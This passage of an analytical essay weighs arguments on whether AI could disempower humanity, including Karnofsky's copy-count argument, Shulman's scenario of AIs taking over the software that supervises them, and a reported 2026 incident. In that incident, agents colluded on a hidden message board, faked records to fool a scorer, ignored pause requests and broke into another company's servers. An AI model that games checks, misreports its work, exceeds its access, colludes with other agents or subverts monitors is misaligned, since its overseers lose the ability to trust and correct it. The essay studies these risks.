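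Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out how people would react. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, although workers and voters have often resisted new technologies. Expectations can also change the outcome, as when customers who believe a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval before the AI arrives.

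Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They argue that people would try to use politics and culture to protect their economic power, while companies would use their growing wealth to push both the other way. Jedlička seems right that a smooth decline without serious conflict is unlikely, but the resistance could still fail, especially if a country that restricted AI fell behind one that didn't.

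### Three lists of requirements

Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied only the risk of human extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

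The RAND researchers found that extinction would be very hard to cause. They thought that even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, many of them in isolated places. The researchers still considered extinction possible, but only if an AI had the goal of causing it, control over important physical systems, the ability to get people's help while hiding its intentions, and the ability to keep running without human support.

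Carlsmith's 2022 report is about AI disempowering humanity, whether or not anyone dies. He describes systems that can make and carry out plans, that understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and that outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power today, such as science, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. He says "some" because a system might not need all of them.

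He also estimated that if some such systems sought power in very harmful ways, there was a 40% chance that they would permanently disempower almost everyone. Together with his other estimates, this gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers loss of control over AI more generally, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, the experts thought that existing systems lacked the abilities this would require but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

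| | RAND | Carlsmith | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Loss of control |
| Abilities | Persuading people and avoiding detection | Planning, understanding power, and beating the best humans at some tasks that bring it | Evading oversight, carrying out long plans and blocking countermeasures |
| Resources | Control of physical systems, and survival without people | Mostly acquired along the way | A setting that gives the system an opportunity |

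None of these lists includes an amount of thinking. Most of the items are abilities or resources that a system either has or lacks for a given purpose. A lot of thinking might help a system get them, for example by finding a flaw in its overseers' software, but it can't simply replace them. An AI that had done a billion intelligence-years of planning would still need somebody or something to carry out the plan.

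RAND's list is the most demanding because it describes what an AI would need to cause human extinction. To keep running without people, an AI would need machines to maintain power stations, make spare parts and repair the machines themselves. An AI that only seized control could leave that work to humans. So an estimate of the labour needed for extinction doesn't apply to a takeover, and a proof that extinction is nearly impossible would be only partly reassuring.

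Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system's effective power depends on its cognitive abilities, autonomy, resources, authority and ability to coordinate, as well as the institutions around it, though they deliberately give no formula. A mediocre system that approves payments at a large bank may have more influence than a brilliant one that only writes essays. They also distinguish what a system is allowed to do from what it can do, because an AI may have technical access to things its operators never authorised it to use.

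### Whether intelligence brings power

Many people in AI define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide range of situations, much as Legg and Hutter do. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, it has little to do with extreme power, since physicists don't run the world.

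Legg and Hutter could reply that their score adds up results from many environments, whereas Stalin was powerful in only one and might have achieved very little without the Soviet state. But this reply supports Patel's main point that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together. An American president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate.

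Patel adds that intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he says that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor. Britain had many people like him, and together they helped make it an empire.

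Katja Grace of AI Impacts made a similar argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might spend much of the day getting water, while Bob can have almost any drink he likes within minutes. Bob's power comes almost entirely from the intelligence of other people, who made discoveries, passed them on and built the institutions that let strangers cooperate. Grace concludes that an AI cleverer than any individual wouldn't necessarily be more powerful than humanity.

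In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that the property to worry about is power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have vastly more power than ancient humans did, with nearly the same brains. They therefore compare AI with people who use tools, including AI, rather than with unaided people. They also expect AI's abilities to be limited on some important tasks. For example, they predict that it won't be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests.

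These arguments show that a very clever AI could start out with almost no power, but they are less convincing as evidence that it would stay that way. Patel compares people with each other, and people differ much less in intelligence than a superintelligence would differ from any of them. Height is a poor guide to who is best in professional basketball because nearly every player is tall, but a player four metres tall would have a large advantage. Most physicists have also never sought power, so their lack of it is weak evidence that intelligence doesn't help in gaining it.

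*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that expecting humans to control a superintelligence determined to stop them is like expecting small children to control an adult, or gorillas to control humans. Both comparisons mix intelligence with other advantages. Adults are also bigger than children and own the house. One unarmed human would find it very hard to control a group of gorillas, and humanity controls them with weapons and organisations that took thousands of years to develop.

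But an AI wouldn't start like Grace's Alice. Developers train it on much of what people have written down, so it would have Bob's inherited knowledge without most of his tools. It might also be able to form a large organisation without earning other people's trust. One reader of Patel's essay replied that human power depends on bringing together people with different abilities and interests, whereas thousands of nearly identical AI copies could pursue the same goals from the start.

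Copies of an AI have already cooperated without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thinks the main purpose was to work out how the test was scored. The incident is strong evidence that copies can organise themselves on a computing task, but much weaker evidence that they could run a factory or keep cooperating for months while people tried to stop them.

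The evidence on persuasion is similarly mixed. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results make a low ceiling on persuasion less plausible. But getting people to give to charity isn't quite the kind of persuasion Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, and convincing a guard to release a dangerous AI would presumably be harder.

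Companies may also give an AI authority because it saves them money, so the AI would not have to persuade anyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to let AI choose suppliers, make investments and hire staff once it does these things better and faster than people. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism. He presents this as an alternative to one AI outthinking humanity, but it is close to the start of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

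Because intelligence and power are different, the sceptic has good reason to ask what an AI can control. Withholding that control could also offer protection. But safety would then depend on institutions refusing to delegate even when delegation is profitable, and the amount of labour a catastrophe requires would hardly matter.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess offers a way to measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. In *odds chess*, the stronger player starts without some pieces. These are three matches between programs and grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess:

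| Year | Program and handicap | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Rybka, one pawn | Jaan Ehlvest | Program won 5½–2½ |
| 2016 | Komodo, a different small handicap in each game | Hikaru Nakamura | Program won 2½–1½ |
| 2020 | Komodo, one knight | David Smerdon | Program lost 5–1 |

Komodo's rating was about 1,000 Elo points above Smerdon's, which implies odds of more than 300 to 1 in its favor in a normal game. Without a knight, Komodo scored one point out of six, as we would expect from a player rated about 280 points below him. The missing knight therefore lowered Komodo's effective rating by nearly 1,300 points. This is a rough estimate, partly because the match had only six games.

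A program can also play better without a knight than Komodo did. Developers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, specifically for odds games. These versions regularly beat grandmasters in fast games when they start without a knight, and they beat many club players when they start without a queen. An ordinary program tends to choose moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, in which case a player who is a knight down is lost. The odds versions do better by avoiding exchanges and creating complicated positions in which people make mistakes.

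In chess, skill can compensate for missing pieces only if the opponent makes mistakes. An extra knight is worth less to a beginner, who may soon lose it, than to a grandmaster. People also do better when they have more time to think. A program with only a king and a pawn loses because the position is so simple that its opponent has few chances to make a mistake.

The same reasoning suggests that people could protect themselves from a cleverer opponent by keeping the situation simple, even if they couldn't match it in more complicated ones. For instance, a rule that two people must approve a dangerous action is harder to get around than one person's judgement. Similarly, an AI confined to a computer that can only answer mathematics questions has fewer ways to use its intelligence than one running a company, much as a chess player with only a king and a pawn has fewer ways to use greater skill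 than one with all the pieces.

Chess is misleading in at least two ways, however. The players can't acquire new pieces by earning money, and a bishop can't change sides. An AI could do both, by selling its services and recruiting people. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that an AI might offer its help to governments with little to lose. On the other hand, Leela learned from a huge number of games, whereas an AI planning to overpower humanity would have had no practice. (How far thinking can replace such experience is a separate question.)

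### An economic model of a powerful AI

Even an AI with every ability and resource on the lists might not destroy humanity. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) assumes that a superintelligence is misaligned, wants resources and is stronger than people, and works out what it would gain by taking everything. In the paper's example, the superintelligence wants zinc, which people own.

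If people can punish theft, and lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI does better by buying the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move to the territory of a rival that takes less. An AI that cares about future income will limit what it takes so that the people who supply its zinc don't leave.

In the next case there are no rivals, and people have nowhere to go. The AI can take everything now, after which people have little reason to produce more, or take a smaller share every year. Let S be what it gets by taking everything, T what it gets each year by taxing, and s what it gets in each later year after taking everything. Its patience is δ (delta), the value today of one unit of zinc next year. Taxing is at least as good as taking everything when

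δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the right-hand side is 60/90, so an AI that values next year's zinc at more than two-thirds of this year's will choose taxation. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could exist for a very long time. He therefore warns that training AI to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could backfire.

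Thompson's last case gives the AI only one chance to take zinc. People can respond by producing just enough for themselves, leaving hardly anything to steal. The AI will then pay in advance for a larger supply if it is patient enough, and otherwise leave them alone. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the AI needs people to produce things. Suppose that, after taking everything, it could use the land and energy with its own machines and get 60 units a year. The right-hand side becomes 60/40, or 1.5. Since δ is always below 1, no amount of patience would make taxation the better choice, so the AI's patience would not protect people.

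Thompson defends the assumption with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at producing zinc, it would gain more by leaving the zinc to them and using its computing power for something more valuable. This is a good reason to expect some trade, but it doesn't guarantee that people can earn enough to live on. After farmers bought tractors, horses could still pull ploughs, but most were no longer worth the cost of their feed. Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about people, and describe AI outbidding them for land and energy.

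Thompson suggests that if an AI needs nothing from people, they could pay it to limit the damage it does, such as pollution. It is unclear what they could offer such an AI. If the AI has no rivals, the good outcome is that it rules humanity indefinitely and takes part of everything people produce. Thompson calls this AI a "rational autocrat" and acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to a slave-owner. People would survive but permanently lose control of their future, so it is debatable whether this outcome counts as avoiding catastrophe.

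So the model gives a reason not to assume that a powerful misaligned system would kill everyone, but it is much less reassuring about loss of control. It also doesn't support the sceptic's claim about enormous amounts of thinking, because Thompson starts by assuming that the AI is strong enough.

### Where optimists and pessimists disagree

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied how people argue about AI in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and label each premise by whether it concerned a fact, a forecast, a cause, a value or a definition. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible.

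For each of those pairs, the language models looked for *root disagreements*, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. If people disagreed about each kind of premise as often as they used it, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
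| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree that human extinction would be terrible. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that good AI systems can restrain bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI to modify itself until no one can control it, and says there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

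Definitions account for surprisingly few disagreements, given how vague the word "intelligence" is. But people often leave their definitions unstated, so the language models may have missed some disagreements over them. Two reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the classification of disagreements. The guests of one podcast are also not a representative sample of experts.

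Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the causes they rely on. Several of the groups are directly about intelligence, and they raise different questions.

| Question | Optimistic argument | Pessimistic argument |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will superintelligence arrive? | Nobody has a credible path to it in the near term (10 speakers) | Self-improving AI will escape human control (10 speakers) |
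| Does intelligence bring good goals? | Genuine intelligence rules out single-minded, catastrophic goals (4 speakers) | A superintelligence could have goals that leave no place for humans (12 speakers) |
| Does greater intelligence bring control? | People can limit how much autonomy an intelligent AI has (3 speakers) | People can't control something that is far more intelligent (4 speakers) |

Patel, Grace and Rendall and colleagues disagree about the last question. The numbers show how many speakers made each argument, so they can't be used to judge who is right. An intelligence test could help answer the first question by showing how fast AI is improving. It would help much less with the other two, because a score doesn't show a system's goals or what its operators let it do.

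Koçak and colleagues list 33 arguments about how quickly AI will become capable and whether people can control it, but the list doesn't include the argument that a catastrophe would take too many years of thinking. In the closest argument, a single speaker says that science uses exponentially more resources to make steady progress and that self-improving AI would face the same problem. Another speaker says the Earth doesn't have enough energy and materials for a runaway AI. Both arguments concern the resources needed to build and run an AI, and neither speaker says how much labour the AI would then need to cause a catastrophe.

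## The argument that human-level systems in large numbers would be enough

If causing a catastrophe takes a great deal of thinking, a large enough number of ordinary minds might be able to do that thinking. In his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering it. He leaves aside whether they would want to, and asks whether AIs with roughly human abilities could succeed if they were already working together to overthrow us.

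His argument has four main premises:

1. The computing power that trains a human-level AI can then run a huge number of copies of it.
2. The copies cooperate with each other against people.
3. They earn money and do research, which lets them run even more copies.
4. They find somewhere to run where people can't shut them down.

From there, he expects them to build or take over enough military equipment to win. He also finds the better-known story plausible, in which a superintelligence invents weapons nobody else could, but he doesn't think the danger depends on it.

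### The original count

Karnofsky takes his numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes that an AI able to do anything a person could do remotely from a computer arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers), and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for

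10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

That is 317 million years, or 317 million copies running for one year each. That many copies is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, and equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

If either assumption is off by a factor of ten, the count is too. Karnofsky says he chose figures that suit an early arrival, and that the report's central estimates would give even more copies. One reader asked whether a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run anything. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it worked.

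### The count with today's models

Developers of the leading models rarely publish their computing figures, but there is a way to estimate the count without them. Processing a token of text in training takes about three times as much computation as generating one afterwards. The computation that trains a language model can therefore generate roughly three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever the model's size:

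copy-years = 3 × training tokens / (tokens per second × 31.6 million seconds)

Tokens per second here means the rate that matches a person's thinking. People speak at three or four tokens per second and might think faster than that. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. The middle row below uses a somewhat higher figure for a leading model today.

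| Training tokens | Tokens per second at human speed | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 30 | 63,000 |
| 50 trillion | 10 | 475,000 |
| 200 trillion | 3 | 6.3 million |

The middle estimate is nearly 700 times lower than Karnofsky's, because the AI he imagines needs far more compute for training, relative to the compute needed to run it, than today's language models do. One reader of his post expected something like this, reasoning that the number of copies would stop growing once developers ran short of new text. That shortage may not last, because models can also learn from answers they generate.

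An estimate based on prices is even lower. The nine copies of Claude in Anthropic's safety experiment each cost $22.50 an hour. At that price, a developer that spent $1 billion on training and the same amount on running copies could run only about 5,000 of them for a year. The two methods needn't conflict, since an agent rereads a lot of text as it works and may process far more in an hour than a person does. But they leave the count uncertain by a factor of more than 1,000. Today's models also can't do everything a remote worker can, and a model that could might cost much more to run.

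If the middle estimate is right, the first human-level AIs would be about a twentieth as numerous as the world's researchers. That is too few to rival humanity, so the argument depends on their numbers growing. At the 25-fold annual growth in MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, 475,000 copies would become about 300 million in two years. At their conservative fivefold rate, this would take four years. However, both rates assume that companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms, whereas AIs hiding from everyone would have to pay for their own growth.

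### Money, allies and a safe place to run

Karnofsky thinks human-level AI systems could threaten humanity if there were enough of them. Each copy might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, programmer or financial trader, and together they might run a "virtual economy" as large as the human one. Most of the copies would run in a few large data centres, which people could switch off or bomb, so they would need at least one "AI headquarters" where they could operate computers and factories without interference.

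The AIs could recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of a share in the future, and these allies could buy the site for them. Since people would officially own the property, the authorities might not notice anything wrong. Even if they did, Karnofsky expects the scale of the threat to stay unclear long enough for governments to hesitate, much as they hesitate to attack some small countries today.

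In Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long worked on AI risk, describes a version of this scenario in which the AIs have no secret headquarters. Developers supervise AI with software, including the programs that train it and any tools for detecting lies. AIs that took control of the computers running this software could make every check show good results. People would then keep supplying electricity, chips and money because everything would seem to be going well.

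In one branch of Shulman's scenario, the AIs wait until governments have built largely automated armies, then take over by refusing an order. In the other, they act early and would have to rely on methods that take a lot of knowledge but little equipment, such as computer attacks or the threat of an engineered disease. He concedes that people could still physically destroy the servers until the AIs either had independent industry or controlled society. He also says that tens of billions of stolen dollars could pay for helpers but not for a national army.

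Patel raised the objection that you can't list the moves a much better chess player will use to beat you. Shulman answered that you can still describe how strong players tend to win. If a takeover is likely, he said, it shouldn't be hard to sketch a few ways it could happen.

Shulman's version weakens the sceptical argument that counts intelligence-years, because people unknowingly do most of the work. The AIs only have to take over the supervision and keep quiet. But he doesn't claim that human-level ability would be enough. He treats the skill of an effective human politician as a minimum, and imagines AI whose biological expertise is far beyond today's. He also assumes that every AI assigned to watch the others would rather join them.

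### Systems less able than people

An AI might succeed without matching people at everything. In an online discussion of how unintelligent a dangerous AI could be, one contributor suggested replacing a single IQ with three quantities. *Technical skill* is the ability to invent new technology or break into secured systems. *Competence* is the ability to make plans, carry them out and adapt when they go wrong. *Hubris* is the AI's estimate of its own competence compared with its actual competence.

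On this view, an AI with no technical skill could take over using existing weapons if it was extremely competent and the world was automated enough. The contributor's example is a fully automated factory that makes armed drones. Besides the AI's mental qualities, the danger then depends on its *access*, meaning what it can reach and control. Access can replace technical skill, since an AI that already controls weapons doesn't have to invent any, but it can't easily replace competence, because the AI could still lose a war with those weapons.

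An overconfident AI might attack too early and fail, giving everyone a warning. An AI might also knowingly attack too early if it expected its developer to replace it soon and concluded that a poor chance was better than none.

Another contributor doubted that an AI less clever than himself could wipe out humanity directly, but thought it might make itself cleverer, which takes only the ability of a good AI researcher. The AI could then start out less capable, but it would still need just as much ability by the time it attacked, so this isn't really a case of a less-than-human system succeeding.

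### The Hugging Face incident

The closest thing to a test of Karnofsky's premises happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on an evaluation. About 1,200 of them contacted each other, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the 1,200 had been given impossible tasks. They used an unauthorised message board to look for ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them.

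According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. After discovering this, OpenAI stopped the test, locked away the model mainly responsible, and delayed its largest training runs. OpenAI says the agents didn't affect its customers' data or services.

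This took surprisingly little labour. If all 1,200 agents had worked without a break from July 8 to July 13 at ten times human speed, they would have supplied about 160 intelligence-years, roughly a twentieth of what Los Alamos used. The case is evidence against the view that every dangerous act by AI requires an enormous amount of thinking, although breaking into a company is far short of overpowering humanity.

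The outside evidence has limits. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI requested the investigation, which focused on a single week. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential information from their report. But they took no payment, read uncensored transcripts, and say that, apart from the removals they mention, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

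### Whether copies would cooperate

Several of Karnofsky's readers found his assumption that the AIs would cooperate with each other the hardest to accept. Different companies will train AIs for different purposes, so the AIs may disagree with each other as much as with us. They would also need a way to trust each other, and one reader argued that any such method would help their overseers too. If AIs can plot by email, for example, a person can pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan.

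Karnofsky replied that his post only asked what would happen if AIs did share the aim. But he thought it reasonably likely that AIs trained in similar ways would have more in common with each other than with people. He added that he would be extremely nervous if humanity's main protection was that AIs able to defeat us couldn't agree among themselves.

The July agents cooperated much more readily than the objection suggests. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group. Cooperating let the group do things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone.

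The agents did not always cooperate. OpenAI describes agents disrupting each other's work and ignoring requests to pause. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. The agents often accepted goals from strangers on the board without question, which supports the reader's point about overseers, since a person posing as an agent could presumably have misled them. They came from two models made by one company and had much the same problem to solve. The incident doesn't show that AIs from rival companies would cooperate, or that any AIs would cooperate against humanity in general.

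This behaviour was not limited to one company's tests. *Updates on AISI's work*, the blog of the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an incident in the institute's own testing in which agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. An October follow-up examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack.

### Shared mistakes

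The similarity that helps copies cooperate can also lead them all to make the same mistake. Suppose a plan has a flaw that each adviser has a 90% chance of missing. If 100 advisers judge independently, the chance that all of them miss it is about 1 in 38,000. If the advisers are identical copies with the same blind spot, that chance may still be close to 90%. A million copies could then be no better than one at spotting the flaw. This problem is separate from the time that large groups spend on coordination.

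The July agents made a mistake of this kind. Within hours of setting up the message board, they could produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They kept working for days, and broke into another company, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI says its version of the scorer made no such check, so the extra work did not improve their scores.

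The copies might have avoided the mistake by submitting the answers and seeing what happened. But they had read a published paper that described such a check, and newcomers picked up the belief from the message board. The episode shows that 1,200 copies aren't necessarily wiser than one, but it is only moderate evidence that copies are especially prone to shared errors, because a group of people could have made the same mistake.

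Developers could make copies' errors less alike by giving them different instructions or combining several models, but this might also weaken cooperation. An attacker who needs both unity and independent judgement would have to balance the two.

### Whether people would notice

Karnofsky expects warning signs before a takeover but doubts that people would act on them in time. He says that civil wars often have warning signs too and still break out quickly once rebels see an opportunity. A reader replied that nearly everyone would have a reason to unite against AI, whereas a civil war divides people.

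People at OpenAI saw some of the signs but didn't understand them. An agent left the first note for other agents on May 12. In late May, a team noticed such messages, as well as internet access that OpenAI had forbidden. In early July, the security team repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the message board. The managers in charge didn't know what the agents had been doing with the board, and the agents soon built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs.

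OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, eight days after the agents gained control of Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. The agents weren't seriously trying to hide from people. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records of what an agent had done, but these were small experiments aimed at the automatic scorer. Agents that tried to deceive human investigators might have gone unnoticed for longer.

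Better monitoring might have caught them much sooner. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the usual safeguards would have detected the attack. The outside investigators didn't check this claim. If it is right, the incident is better evidence of careless testing than of the difficulty of catching AIs. But extra monitoring would stop helping once AIs took over the monitoring software, which is how Shulman's scenario begins.

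### Electricity, chips and repairs

AIs need electricity and replacement parts, and today people supply both. Two of Karnofsky's readers disagreed about how much this would protect us. One argued that AIs would need robots able to run the entire economy before killing everybody. The other answered that the AIs would only have to keep running until they could make what they lacked, and that if their first chip took 30 years to manufacture, they could use existing chips and scrap metal in the meantime.

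The first reader conceded that AIs would not need an entire economy, but said they would still need something like the economy of a city. Robots would have to run power stations, deliver fuel, gather materials and build more robots, with spares in case a storm flooded the factory. The reader guessed that this would take many thousands of human-shaped robots, perhaps a million, and thought existing ones were far from good enough. This seems a strong reason to think that no AI could do without people soon, however many copies it had.

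AIs' dependence on human workers offers much less protection against a seizure of control than against extinction. People could continue to run the power stations because they didn't know what had happened, because AIs paid them, or because they were afraid to stop. Historical slave revolts, which usually failed, are a weak comparison because slaveholders relied on other people to guard their slaves, while companies may rely on AIs to guard AIs.

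Waiting until robots are good enough would also be risky for the AIs, because developers would keep building new models, and a later one might have different goals and more ability. So an AI may have to choose between acting before it can support itself and giving rivals time to appear. Shulman's AIs would avoid this choice if they controlled the training of their successors, but that again requires them to have taken over the developer's systems first.

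### Tests of self-replication

Karnofsky's fourth premise holds only if copies can set themselves up on new computers and stay there. UK AISI tests for this ability with a set of tasks called RepliBench, which covers obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files out of its developer's systems, installing the copy elsewhere and keeping it running. When the institute introduced the tasks in 2025, the models it tested succeeded at many parts but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

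UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains its latest self-replication results. UK AISI says that several of the necessary abilities were improving only in controlled, simplified environments, though press coverage, such as Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, stressed the speed of the improvement. The results cover models from the third quarter of 2025, and the institute's blog listed no newer self-replication test by late October 2026. The results therefore provide little evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.

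A model that fails a test of an essential part of self-replication probably can't replicate itself, but UK AISI warns that passing every such test wouldn't guarantee that it could. Keeping the copies running is the hardest part to simulate, because real companies would be trying to remove them.

### The distance to an existential threat

The July incident came closer to some of Karnofsky's premises than to others.

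| What his argument needs | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A population that can rival humanity | About 1,200 agents in contact |
| A common aim of disempowering people | A common aim of passing a test |
| Their own money and computers | Agents that depended on OpenAI's computers, with temporary access to other companies' |
| Survival after people discover them | OpenAI stopped the runs |

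Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped analyse the break-in, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was finding out what it could do, was fairly cautious about it, and "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI nevertheless calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other companies' models to have comparable abilities soon.

One of the three outside investigators, speaking personally, goes further, saying the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the simple cheating seen six months earlier. She expects that within another six months, leading AIs will be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. She fears, much as Shulman does, that the company would then supply computers and better models to agents it no longer controls.

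"Halfway" reasonably describes the agents' willingness to cooperate, deceive a scorer and ignore rules, but it greatly overstates their progress towards acquiring money and equipment and being able to survive removal, which had barely begun. Karnofsky's argument would have much stronger support if a group of copies paid for its own computers and was still running months after its developer had tried to delete it.

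## The argument that a far greater intelligence would need little time

Karnofsky's argument works even if no AI is cleverer than a person. Yudkowsky has long made a different argument: that a mind far faster and cleverer than ours could finish any amount of thinking before people noticed it had started. The best-known version of his argument is a short story, probably the parable about a civilisation of geniuses that came up in the comments on Alexander's essay.

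### A planet of geniuses with ten years for each picture

In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), genetic selection has raised humanity's average IQ to 140. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, about one star every second. Each change encodes one bit, a one or a zero. The flickering stops after seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. Another grid arrives every ten years after that.

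The grids are frames of a video from a universe with different physics. From the first frame, physicists guess they are looking at objects in a five-dimensional space. The second frame supports the guess and shows some objects moving. The third shows how the motion changes, and by the fifth the physicists can predict nearly the whole picture in advance. The senders turn out to be slow and rather stupid beings running our universe as a simulation. Humanity eventually persuades them to provide an internet connection, breaks into their computers, and tricks one of them into mixing proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines. This takes three days for the senders but half a billion years for humanity.

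The humans stand for an AI and the senders for us. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

He doesn't say how many people study the grids, only that almost all of Earth's brainpower turns to the problem at first. If ten million people, about as many as the world's researchers today, kept working on it, each grid would get 100 million intelligence-years, or 24 per bit. With a billion people, each grid would get 10 billion, or about 2,400 per bit. These people would be unusually able, since one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein.

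Later in the story, most people are frozen and a crew of nine supergeniuses runs the Earth. Nine people working for half a billion years supply 4.5 billion intelligence-years. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that 100 million people pass through the crew, if each serves 45 years.

| Work in the story | Intelligence-years | Time for 100 million copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Studying one grid, with ten million people | 100 million | 1 year |
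| Studying one grid, with a billion people | 10 billion | 100 years |
| The crew's whole half a billion years | 4.5 billion | 45 years |
| Working out how the senders' proteins fold, with nine people for a century | 900 | 5 minutes |

A sceptic can cite the story to support the claim that an AI would need an enormous amount of thinking. Even Yudkowsky, who is more worried about AI than almost anyone, gives a planet of geniuses decades to understand a few pictures and half a billion years to escape. But the senders still lose within three days by their own clock, so the amount of thinking required doesn't protect them.

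The half a billion years results mostly from how fast the humans think. They run about 60 billion times as fast as the senders, far beyond any speed that people forecast for AI, and spend nearly all of that time waiting for replies. If they were only a thousand times as fast, the same three days would feel like eight years, and the crew would supply 74 intelligence-years. The sceptic therefore can't use 4.5 billion intelligence-years as a labour requirement. Protein folding is the only hard scientific problem that Yudkowsky puts a time on. It takes the crew about a century, a figure he also invented.

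### A nation of scientists, and one night on 200,000 chips

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, made the argument without aliens. It describes superintelligence as equivalent to at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each would do about two centuries of thinking every week. A million of them would supply 10 billion intelligence-years a year, so they would match the crew's 4.5 billion in less than six months.

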